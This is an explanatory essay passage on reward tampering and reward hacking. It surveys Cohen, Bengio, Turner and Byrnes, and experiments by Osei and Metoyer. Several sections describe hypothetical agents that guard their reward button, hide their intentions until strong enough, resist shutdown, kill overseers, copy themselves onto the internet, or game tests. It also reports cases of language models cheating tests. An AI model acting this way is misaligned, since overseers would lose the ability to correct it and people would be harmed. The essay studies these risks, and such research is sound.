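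Their running example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks. The agent's first action, A₁, affects the state of the grid at the next step, S₂, which determines the reward, R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

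To get more reward, the agent has to move the diamonds, as the designer intended.

In a second version, the reward function is itself part of the grid. Two squares hold the numbers d and k, and the reward is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + k × (rocks in the goal area).

Each number flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. At the start the numbers are wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks. A user elsewhere on the grid sets them to the correct values if the agent passes by. The designer relies on the agent to visit the user and keep off the number squares.

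With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the correct values give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. If both numbers are +1, the same two objects earn 2. The best plan for a standard agent is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike. Write Θ₂ for the reward function in force at the second step. The diagram now contains another path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

This path creates the incentive because the agent can use it to raise its reward without moving any diamonds. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid the user, whose correction would make its rocks lower its reward.

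In the third version, the agent can in effect tape fake diamonds over its camera. The camera shows four squares of the grid, and each visit to a special square adds one fake diamond to the picture. After four visits, the agent walks to the goal area and collects the largest possible reward, though the real diamond hasn't moved. A fifth fake would have removed the fakes from the picture. The agent's action changes how the camera represents the grid, which changes the picture and therefore the reward.

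In the hospital example, the machine's action is supposed to affect the patient, the patient's condition leads the doctor to press the button, and the press produces the reward. If the machine can also mislead the doctor, its action can cause the press without going through the patient. Cohen's sheet of paper is an example of the same kind of shortcut.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has no reason to influence something if no path in the diagram runs through it. If a path does, the agent may have a reason but doesn't necessarily, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by changing that function.

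Tampering can also have a drawback for the agent. If the agent steers by the same camera that determines its reward, it can't cover the lens with fake diamonds without losing sight of the grid. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes that drawback, so this seemingly sensible precaution could make tampering more attractive. Everitt and colleagues then propose agents whose objectives lack the dangerous paths.

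### After the agent has secured the press

Suppose an agent has found a way to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. One might expect it to do nothing else, because it already gets the maximum reward and no longer needs patients or diamonds to earn it. The engineers would find it broken, switch it off and try another design.

The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggest to Cohen that an agent should change a line of its own code before it tries to take over the world, because changing the code looks much easier. Cohen answers that this hack isn't enough for an agent that plans far ahead. If the agent only set its reward to the maximum, the operators would notice and shut it down the next day, and the rewards would stop.

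Some invented numbers show how much protection could be worth. The agent earns 1 a step for up to 1,000 steps, and after each step there is a chance q that it loses the button for good. Its expected total is

[1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰] / q.

If q is 1 in 1,000, the agent can expect about 632. If it finds a way to cut q to 1 in 10,000, it can expect about 952. It already had the highest possible reward at every step, so the extra 320 or so comes from making it less likely that someone takes the button away.

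A gain that large would justify building the protection even if it took 190 steps, during which the agent earned nothing and ran the old risk. It would also justify a plan with up to about a 1 in 3 chance of losing the button immediately, if success brought the lower risk. Idling is therefore the best plan only if the agent can't reduce the risk without too much delay or danger of losing the button, or if it doesn't care much about the later steps.

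But the gains shrink as the button becomes safer. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, perfect protection would add only another 48, and the agent would refuse any plan with more than about a 5% chance of immediate failure. So if people hardly threatened the agent, it would have little reason to start a fight it might lose.

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that the agent would never stop trying to make it more likely that its camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and using more energy could always reduce some of these risks. People would then be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, while it tried to "secure a fortress around its camera". The agent has no reason to save energy unless wasting it lowers its expected reward, so even a tiny improvement in safety is reason enough to use more. This conclusion depends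 on the assumptions about the agent's power as well as the arithmetic. If the agent couldn't be confident of winning, the risk of competing with people could outweigh the small improvement in safety.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar result by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In a simple case, the only possible rewrite turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to output 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until it becomes the simpleton, which gets 0. Maximizing reward is therefore equivalent to preserving its code, so the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

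An agent doesn't always have to take over its surroundings to survive. Ring and Orseau say that the goal-seeking agent, which faces similar dangers, might find a safe place to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They also describe an environment that briefly deletes a survival agent whenever it takes a certain action. After a while the agent never tries that action again, even if the danger has passed. A machine like this might be timid rather than aggressive, but it would be no better at curing patients, and its operators would still have trouble replacing it.

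### Bengio's bear

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why good behaviour in training may not last. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish. Once the cub is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do the tricks. Similarly, an AI might have no chance to tamper with its rewards during training, but later work out how its computer stores them. It could then see that a high number had appeared in a certain memory location each time it succeeded, whatever the task.

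The training record fits "please the humans" just as well as "raise the number in memory", which was Cohen's starting point. The report argues that, for an agent like this, writing to the memory location itself would be the uniquely correct lesson to draw from training, but that holds only if the agent already treats reward as its aim and can foresee that the tampering will work. An agent that had come to care about pleasing people would not be making a mistake if it left the memory alone.

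Bengio and colleagues then consider what a reward maximiser would do while it was still too weak to tamper safely. The operators could switch it off if they discovered an early attempt, so its best plan would be to behave well, hide its intentions and gain power until it could protect both itself and its reward from interference. It might then disempower or kill the people who could shut it down. The mere possibility of tampering later would thus give the agent a reason to protect itself and deceive people now. A clean record would also be less reassuring, because an agent waiting to tamper would behave like an honest one until it was strong enough.

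Cohen and coauthors call this scenario speculative and don't claim that current systems could carry it out. They cite the 2022 paper for the claim that tampering is optimal, and they describe its assumptions as mild. Cohen is also an author of that paper, so it isn't independent support. The assumptions include that experiments have little downside and that the agent can overpower humanity, so "mild" seems generous.

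Cohen himself describes a case in which the argument for seizing control breaks down. Suppose a person uses a keyboard to report how satisfied she is. An agent that believed its reward came from her satisfaction, rather than from the keystrokes, might not seize control, because she probably wouldn't be satisfied if it did. Whether the satisfaction button works as its proponents hoped therefore depends on which of the two the agent believes its reward comes from.

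### Discounting, short horizons and bounded reward

Bengio and colleagues assume that the agent adds up its expected rewards until the end of time. Many reinforcement learning agents discount the future instead, so that each step counts for slightly less than the one before. Others consider only a few steps ahead. The table shows the same calculation about guarding the button for these agents. The agents that discount have no final step.

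| How the agent values the future | Expected total, risk of 1 in 1,000 a step | Expected total, risk of 1 in 10,000 a step | Gain from guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all equal | 632 | 952 | 319 |
| Each step counts 99% as much as the last | 91.0 | 99.0 | 8.0 |
| Each step counts 90% as much as the last | 9.91 | 9.99 | 0.08 |
| 10 steps, all equal | 9.96 | 10.00 | 0.04 |

Discounting by 10% a step reduces the value of the guard from about 319 steps' reward to less than a tenth of one step's reward, so the agent would have little reason to protect its button. How reassuring this is depends on how long a step lasts. At a discount of only 1% a step, an agent whose steps last a tenth of a second is nearly indifferent to anything a few minutes away, while one whose steps last a week still cares about next year.

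A short horizon weakens the earlier part of Cohen's argument too, because a test uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. He says on Hear This Idea that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave as he fears, and that he finds it hard to imagine one taking over the world to improve its next hour. But he worries that if a timer ends the hour, the agent may be able to keep the rewards coming by disabling the timer. The designers should therefore ask how long that would take, which may be much less time than seizing power would.

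An agent with a short horizon can still learn from every earlier episode while caring only about the current one. But the short horizon limits the work people can give it. An agent that ignores everything after the next hour has no reason to choose a treatment that takes a month to work. It also still has a reason to fool the doctor into pressing the button when the goal hasn't been achieved, if it can do so within the hour.

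Bounding reward could be a more direct cure, because an agent that already has the maximum can't want any more, but in theory the result depends on what the bound applies to. Researchers have also tried bounding reward in an experiment. In the calculations about guarding the button, the agent never earns more than 1 a step, but it still gains by protecting its reward in later steps. Ring and Orseau's survival result even relies on that limit, which makes staying alive equivalent to getting the maximum reward.

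A limit on the total has a different effect. Suppose that an agent values its first 100 presses and no others. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises its expected total from about 95 to 99.5. After the hundredth press, it loses nothing if someone takes the button away. It might keep guarding the button if it doubted its count. If it trusts the count, it no longer has a reason to resist the engineers or to treat the hospital's patients.

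## Whether a trained agent comes to want the button

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume an agent that already plans to get as much reward as it can. When a hospital trains a machine by rewarding it each time the doctor presses the button, the machine's aims come from the learning procedure rather than directly from the hospital. Those aims might concern reward, the button or the patients.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward probably won't be a trained agent's main aim. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In the hospital, a reward optimizer would rather have the button pressed while the patient stays sick than have the patient cured and the button left unpressed. As long as every press comes with a cure, the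 hospital can't tell from the record which its machine would choose.

### What reward does during training

Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Researchers call this credit assignment. Here, the strengthened thoughts were about pizza and friends. If the person had been thinking about activating their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought instead, and they might have come to care about reward for its own sake.

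Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the trash and grab it. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates, and considers pressing it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in the robot's history has given it a reason to want that.

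REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods of this type, shows why the history matters. After each trial it changes the agent's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a),

where a is the action the agent took, π(a) is the probability it had given to that action, R is the reward and α sets the size of the change. The rule makes a rewarded action more likely. It can't directly reward an action the agent has never taken.

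So it matters whether the agent ever stumbled on the button. If it has a chance ε of doing so in each of N trials, the chance that it has done so at least once is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

If ε, the chance of pressing the button in each trial, were one in a million (an invented figure), the chance of at least one press would be about 1% after 10,000 trials and over 99.99% after 10 million. Turner's argument is therefore much more reliable for a short training run than for a very long one, unless somebody keeps the button out of reach.

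A common argument that trained agents will want reward is that training selects for agents that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours wanting red objects as much as wanting reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass them on. Selection therefore doesn't settle whether an agent will want reward, though this doesn't make reward-seeking unlikely. Where the button can be pressed without the goal being achieved, selection favours getting it pressed.

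Some learning methods are proven to reach the best possible policy for reward. Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to real agents, because a real agent can't try everything, and one that tried to would soon kill itself. If the proofs applied to people, he says, anyone for whom cocaine would be hugely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take it. He accepts that AIXI, the ideal behind Ring and Orseau's agents, is a reward maximiser by definition. He therefore doesn't refute their result, but he questions whether it describes any agent that people will train.

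### Aims that come before the button

Turner expects a capable robot to avoid the button deliberately, because it would foresee that pressing the button would make it care about presses and then stop putting trash away. Most other aims would give an agent the same reason to avoid the button.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change its values. Once it controlled the button, a hospital AI that had learned a slightly wrong idea of health would keep treating patients according to that idea, and the doctor could no longer correct it.

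Turner also considers an agent that presses the button early, while it is still exploring, and accepts that credit assignment would then make it more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of the crib. His argument therefore depends on the agent acquiring its other aims before it reaches the button.

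One commenter on the essay proposed a test in which an agent has a simple task near its starting point, and a set of buttons elsewhere on the grid determines its reward. An automatic system sets the buttons to match the agent's success at the task 99% of the time and at random otherwise. The commenter predicted that an agent trained by plain gradient descent would almost never learn to use the buttons if random settings lowered its reward. The commenter also predicted that a sizeable fraction of agents that plan with a model would learn to use them, and that agents designed to explore would do so most successfully. Turner replied that his own predictions were roughly the same. If these predictions are right, improvements that help agents solve hard problems would also make them more likely to find the button.

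In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. These adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world to plan with. The original text had suggested that the key lessons also held for agents with a model. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer gwern disputed this, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. The dispute matters because an agent able to outwit a doctor would probably use a model to plan.

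### How to make an agent want a press

Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera who focuses on brain algorithms, writes about agents that plan. In a model-based actor-critic agent, a world model predicts what a plan would lead to, and a value function (the critic) judges how good the plan seems. Rewards then correct the value function. Byrnes thinks people's brains learn in roughly this way.

*Reward button alignment* (2025) explains how to make such an agent want a person to press a button. The designers first let it learn about the world, for example from videos. They then switch off its other drives, such as curiosity, and set its learned values to zero so that nothing competes with the button. Making the other drives much weaker might be enough. They also give it a video feed so that it sees each press immediately before the reward arrives.

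Then somebody has to press the button a few times. Telling the agent about the button isn't enough, just as hearing about a drug doesn't make a person addicted to it. A simple learning rule shows why a few presses might be enough. Let V be the value the agent gives to a press, and let each experience move V halfway towards the reward received. If V starts at 0 and each press brings a reward of 1, the first three presses raise V to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, needed millions of rewards to play well, but Byrnes doesn't think all reinforcement learning needs so many. A person can taste a delicious meal once and then plan skilfully to get back to the restaurant.

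The person can now offer to press the button if the agent does a task. In Byrnes's example, the agent starts with $100,000 and has to make a billion dollars, which it does only to get the button pressed. After withdrawing the billion, the person waits a year, checking for crimes and other "funny business", before pressing. The agent has to believe the person will press, so Byrnes recommends building a record of keeping such promises.

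Byrnes thinks it is generally hard to give an AI a chosen aim, but he calls making it want the button "easy mode". A press is a conspicuous event that comes just before the reward every time, so credit assignment can easily attach to it. An abstract aim such as being helpful has no comparably clear event. He also assumes security good enough to stop the agent from manipulating people or seizing the button.

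### The press, the wire and the number

In each of Byrnes's training presses, the agent sees the press on video, a finger moves the button, a signal travels down a wire, and a computer stores a reward number. The agent could come to want any of these four events, because they always occur together in training. When the agent finds a shortcut, some of them occur without the others.

| What the agent wants | A shortcut that would satisfy it | Does the shortcut bring reward? |
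|---|---|---|
| The sight of a press | Playing a recording of an old press | No |
| The press itself | Frightening the doctor into pressing | Yes |
| The signal in the wire | Shorting the wire behind the wall | Yes |
| The stored reward number | Writing a high number into memory | Yes |

In an exchange with Byrnes, one critic doubted that training would make an agent want the button press itself. He argued that a dim agent would enjoy videos of presses, a cleverer one would care about the button, and one slightly cleverer than that would notice the wire running from the button to its own reward circuit. The designers would have to get the agent's intelligence just right, which he called "awfully delicate". He thought people care about the outside world because evolution built that concern into them, so designers might also have to build it into the agent rather than rely on the agent to learn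 it.

Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the videos. In the example above, the agent expects a video to be worth 0.875 but gets no reward from it, so its estimate of the video's value falls to about 0.44 after one viewing and 0.22 after two.

Byrnes argues that an agent that wants the button pressed can understand the wiring perfectly and still not want to short it, as a person can understand cocaine without wanting to take it. The agent judges every plan by its current values, under which a press is the best thing in the world. Shorting the wire would destroy the button and make the agent stop caring about it. This is why Byrnes compares wanting a press to wanting food. He thinks the agent probably wouldn't also want reward for its own sake, but he can't rule it out.

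The two replies don't give equal protection. Experience corrects an agent that wants the video, because the video brings no reward, but it wouldn't correct an agent that shorted the wire, because that brings the full reward. Byrnes accepts that a single success would leave the agent hooked. So wanting the press is stable only while the agent never tries the wire. This is close to Turner's condition about the button, but applied to the wire. Byrnes relies on security to keep the agent away from the wire, and concedes that security won't hold against a superintelligence.

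Another commenter pointed out that human addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, or look for a better one. The commenter suggested that an agent might likewise remove its desire for the button, or come to want something only loosely related to it. Byrnes answered that addicts are torn because they have many other drives, which his recipe turns off. He said an agent that started wanting other red buttons would press them, get no reward and lose interest. He added that he was assuming a system that never stops learning, while the commenter was imagining one that stops once its makers release it.

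Another reason for doubt is that habits that help an agent predict presses, such as valuing knowledge or resources, might become aims in their own right once the agent is clever enough to reflect on its aims. More experience of the button might not remove them, since knowledge and resources do help the agent get presses.

### A terrible plan worth studying

Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because the agent would care only about the button being pressed, never about the person. Like Cohen, he expects a capable enough agent to seize the button and, if it can, wipe out the people who might interfere. He isn't sure what it would do afterwards, because it would be judging plans unlike anything it had been rewarded for. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or even domesticate humans into a species of enthusiastic button pressers.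 He also suspects the arrangement would be cruel, like addicting a person to a drug and then offering doses for obedience.

He studies the plan partly because he expects people to try it, and partly because it helps clarify disputed questions about how agents acquire aims. The plan is also less absurd as a temporary measure. The person could ask the agent for a better way to align AI, and press the button if the answer was convincing. But a convincing answer might still be wrong, since experts already disagree about which plans would work. The agent might also find it easier to take the button than to solve the problem.

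The person could have two copies of the agent debate the proposed plan, and reward whichever was more persuasive. Byrnes finds this interesting but doesn't expect it to work, because both copies would gain by cooperating to capture the buttons. He thinks solving alignment and explaining the solution to a person is harder than talking somebody into connecting the agent to the internet, though nobody has measured the difficulty of either task. One commenter was more hopeful, at least about intermediate systems, and suggested that an agent seeking reward within a single episode might be easier to manage than one scheming for a long-term aim of its own.

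The designers could also hide the button. In Byrnes's example, the operators sometimes pause the agent after it sends an email, read the email and choose a score. The reward arrives as soon as they restart the agent, so from its point of view the reward follows directly from sending the email, and it never sees anyone press a button. A commenter noted that this closely resembles Turner's robot, which learns to value putting trash away. Byrnes thinks both arguments are right, since Turner denies that every agent must come to want the button and Byrnes shows how to produce one that does.

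He doesn't think hiding the button is enough, though. The operators reward emails that look good to them, so the agent could learn to value seeming to complete its task. If they punish the misbehaviour they catch, it could learn to avoid getting caught. He expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet, where it could gain power. The hospital machine would no longer want the button pressed, but it might want patients to look well to the doctor.

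In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026), Byrnes gives reasons to expect this kind of aim. If an agent gets a reward when its supervisor smiles, "I want the supervisor to smile" is an easier idea to learn than "I want to be nice". The smile also comes closer in time to the reward and goes with it more reliably. Turner gives reliability much less weight. The commenter who proposed the buttons test asked him what would happen if reward always followed the button but followed the goal only 99.5% of the time. Turner thought this would change little unless the agent found the button by exploring early in training. In a hospital with an imperfect doctor, reward would also follow the button more reliably than the goal, so the hospital would need to know whether Byrnes or Turner is right.

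### Do the arguments carry over to language models?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a large language model learns to imitate text, most of it written by people, by predicting it. Companies then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. Byrnes's warning in the July FAQ is about future systems that choose their actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans. He mostly excludes today's language models, though his impression is that reinforcement learning does push them slightly towards ruthlessness.

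He defends that exclusion in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), arguing that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning conveys far less information than an hour spent on imitation. One commenter replied that information is the wrong thing to count, because a model uses space on facts that have no bearing on safety, such as which pastry a particular bakery is famous for, while its goals may take up very little space and matter enormously.

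Byrnes largely agreed but added that goals can also come from imitation. A pretrained model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, the same prediction can become an action. The commenter also said that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes a model's learned niceness. Byrnes couldn't derive one from first principles, but said existing models now provide some evidence. The objection seems right, though limited. We can't tell from the amount of information whether a model wants its tests to pass.

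Turner has changed part of his view since 2022, when he wrote that he hadn't yet analysed pretrained language models. He had thought an agent would form its main aims before it had any concept of reward. A language model already has the concept when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. Its training data also includes many descriptions of AIs that seek reward, which it might imitate. He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself.

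Byrnes focuses more on behaviour in *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026). He argues that imitation gives a model human vices. Training on people's approval makes it flatter them, and training on another model's approval teaches it to trick that model in cases too hard for that model to judge. When an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, does the judging, the model may do anything that makes the check pass, like a literal-minded genie. His example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

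All but the first of these methods use a button, which may be a person's preference, a model's approval or a passed test. But Byrnes says he is describing behaviour, and leaves open whether language models have deep motives. A model that forces a test to pass might want the pass or, as Turner would expect, it might have a habit that training strengthened.

A commenter on the August post questions how far language models differ from Byrnes's agents that never stop learning. The commenter says the agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board as a makeshift memory, which turned their short-term goal of solving tasks into a lasting one. If so, a group of models could develop a more persistent aim than training had given any of them, even with no further updates to the models.

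### Cheating when no reward is paid

People often call it "reward hacking" when a released model lies or cheats on a task. Byrnes objected to this use after users reported such behaviour in OpenAI's o3. He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by a strategy that the reward's designers didn't want. A released model normally receives no reward, so its cheating can't be reward hacking in that sense. The model may have been rewarded for cheating in training and kept the habit, or it may never have cheated in training but still have become ruthless about results, which later led it to cheat.

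Replies to Byrnes partly defended the common usage. One quoted Anthropic, which said its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to suit particular tests because of reward hacking during training. Anthropic's explanation fits Byrnes's definition, since it describes the later behaviour as a consequence of reward hacking. Another reply proposed keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" when a model exploits the wording of a user's task.

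Turner complains that "reward hacking" covers both an agent that seeks reward for its own sake and one that finds an unintended way to do a task. His 2022 essay was only about the first kind, so a model that writes the expected answers into its code isn't a counterexample. A better test would offer the model a choice between a higher reward with the task undone and a finished task with no reward. Even the model's written reasoning might not reveal its motive, because a model that writes "I need a high reward" may just mean that it wants to do well.

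## What experiments have found

Researchers have mostly tested whether an agent ends up with a high reward and an unfinished task when its situation allows it, which is an easier question than the one Turner's test would settle. We can learn a good deal from their results about how agents behave, but much less about what they want. The agents also got the reward in different ways, by misleading the judge, gaming the rule or taking over the signal.

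### Fooling a camera and a sensor

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, for training an agent to pursue a goal that nobody has written down. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A program then looks for the reward function that best explains these choices, and the agent trains on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took the person less than an hour.

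The same work produced the robot gripper that placed itself in front of its object and only seemed to hold it. The robot misled the judge, but nothing suggests that it knew it was being judged. Some early clips probably happened to look like grasps, people preferred them, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth.

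Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a similar weakness into a simulated cleaning robot in order to measure it. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or throw a rug over the dirt. A simple sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, including those where a rug hides the dirt.

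Osei first wrote two programs by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The program that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, the highest possible score, but delivered no dirt to the bin. The program that always used the bin averaged slightly lower, at 23.9, but delivered 3.6 of the 4 patches.

A neural network trained on the sensor's reward alone also learned to hide it. After 500 attempts of 40 steps each, it scored 23 and delivered nothing. Osei calls this specification gaming, but the robot also made the sensor count dirty squares as clean. The rule that turned the sensor's count into a reward worked as intended.

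Osei then trained a second network with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for finishing an attempt with dirt still on board. This network never used the rug. It delivered two of the four patches and scored the same 23. The change in behavior can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second network also trained for 800 attempts instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

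The penalty also relied on Osei knowing every way to fool the sensor. In this small world, every patch that stops looking dirty has reached the bin, ended up under a rug or stayed inside the robot, so

gain in sensor score = patches delivered + penalised acts.

Osei checks this against both networks and reports 2 = 0 + 2 for one and 3 = 2 + 1 for the other. But two robots that start on the same map and finish with the same score should have gained the same amount, so one of the reported figures is probably wrong. The results come from a single layout, and Osei doesn't claim they carry over to others.

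### A reward with a cap, and an action that resets it

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether limiting how much reward a signal can ever give makes cheating pointless for agents in two small grid worlds. In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells and chooses among seven actions. Reaching the goal gives a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for a quicker solution.

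An agent that starts out acting at random rarely gets through all these stages, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. Metoyer gave the agents three artificial needs: to explore, to grasp something and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object or changing the state of the door sets the matching need to 0.

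The drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the fall in the drive:

r = D(before the step) − D(after the step).

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. If the agent immediately gets a new view, its need to explore falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the reward is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, ignoring how much the needs grow in that step. The reward is negative when the needs grow and nothing relieves them.

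In some runs, Metoyer also made the seventh action, which otherwise does nothing, a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step gave the agent the full reward of 0.75, although it had no key and the door was still shut. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering, since the press changes only the needs that the reward function takes as input.

However often it presses, no agent can collect more than 0.75 from this signal in one episode. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on up to the last step, T. The rewards add up to

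(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

because every drive in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. D_T can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. A press only makes the next drive 0, so the proof covers agents that press. The cap also holds if later rewards count for less.

The cap makes a second press nearly worthless. If the needs grow by 1/160 a step, then sixteen steps after a press each need has climbed back to 0.1 and the drive to 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward by then, and pressing again returns exactly that amount.

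Metoyer trained the agents for two million steps a run with PPO, a widely used method that Turner's essay also covers. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. The agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it, from the same random starting points.

The 80 runs cover two growth rates, each with and without advantage normalisation, a rescaling of the training signal. All nine failures without the reset action came from one of these four settings, so the action made a large difference in that setting and an even larger one in the other three. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents solved it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

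### A failure of learning

The agents preferred the button to the task even though the button gave less reward. An agent that presses the button but never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75 per episode, while the shortest solution to a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps and earns about 0.98. An agent that presses the button once at the start and then completes the task can earn nearly all of both rewards, or about 1.7.

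After the experiments, Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task. At every growth rate where the agents had the reset action, the best plan Metoyer compared was to press the button once or twice and still solve the task. Even with discounting, this plan earned at least 1.46, nearly double the cap. However, the calculation is for an agent that can see the whole grid, and Metoyer didn't work out the best plan for one with a limited view.

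This is why the result is a failure of learning. Ring and Orseau, and later Cohen, reasoned about agents that plan well enough to get the most reward. Such an agent would have pressed the button and then opened the door. The agents trained with PPO did badly by both the designer's standard and their own reward.

Unlike Olds's rats, the trained agents did not press the button constantly. At the slower growth rate, they pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the normalisation, and at the faster rate on 27% or 19%. A policy that picked among the seven actions at random would press it on 14% of steps. The rest of the agents' behaviour was also close to random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and they usually wandered until time was nearly up. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they still collected 93–96% of the maximum reward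 available from the needs.

Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, and the typical agent first did so after about 27,000 of its two million steps. But of the 77 that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had made real progress on the task before falling back. Metoyer had expected at least 16. Most of the agents therefore never learned the task, so it would be wrong to describe them as lured away from it.

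Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. A random agent presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, and each press eliminates all three needs, so the agent probably collects most of the reward the signal can give before it has learned anything. It is then trained largely on small, immediate rewards for pressing at the right moment. The reward for reaching the goal is rare and may have little effect by comparison. If this is right, capping the signal's total reward doesn't help much, because the problem is how easily and how soon the agent collects it.

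A comparison in DoorKey with normalisation fits this account. Agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the three needs, with slow growth and no reset action, raised this to 20 of 20. Adding the reset action, which let agents satisfy the needs directly instead of by handling keys and doors, cut it to 1 of 20. Without normalisation the comparison is uninformative, because agents with only the task reward failed in all 20 runs.

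### What a price on each press did

In the DoorKey setting with slow growth and normalisation, Metoyer then penalised the agents for pressing the button. The table shows the results, with medians in the last two columns.

| Price per press | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent pressing | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
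| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 |

A small penalty is enough to deter pressing, even though a press on the first step still yields 0.65 after a penalty of 0.1. An agent that solves the task relieves most of its needs anyway when it takes the key and opens the door. In a simplified version of the grid, Metoyer calculated that pressing adds only about 0.012 to the value of the best plan, so the best plan drops the press once the penalty exceeds 0.0114.

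That threshold lies between the penalty that failed (0.01 per press) and the one that worked (0.1), but the trained agents weren't following the best plan, so it may not be the whole explanation. The penalty also adds up for an agent that presses all the time. At 0.01, the typical agent pressed 27 times an episode and lost 0.27, well below the 0.75 available. At 0.1, it would have lost 2.7 for the same number of presses. Metoyer didn't test any penalties in between, so we don't know where the change happens or how sudden it is.

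Even with a penalty of 0.1, seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once an episode, although they went on to solve the task. Agents with this penalty also learned more slowly. Over the whole of training, they succeeded in about 60% of episodes, compared with 82% for agents with a penalty of 1 and 90% for agents without the reset action. This approach also relied on a program that recorded every press and penalized each one.

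### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments. Of the 94 predictions, 60 came true, 32 failed and 2 couldn't be decided. Many overlap, so Metoyer also groups them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed.

One of Metoyer's failed predictions was too pessimistic. Metoyer predicted that only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task at a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing the button even though the best plan was to stop.

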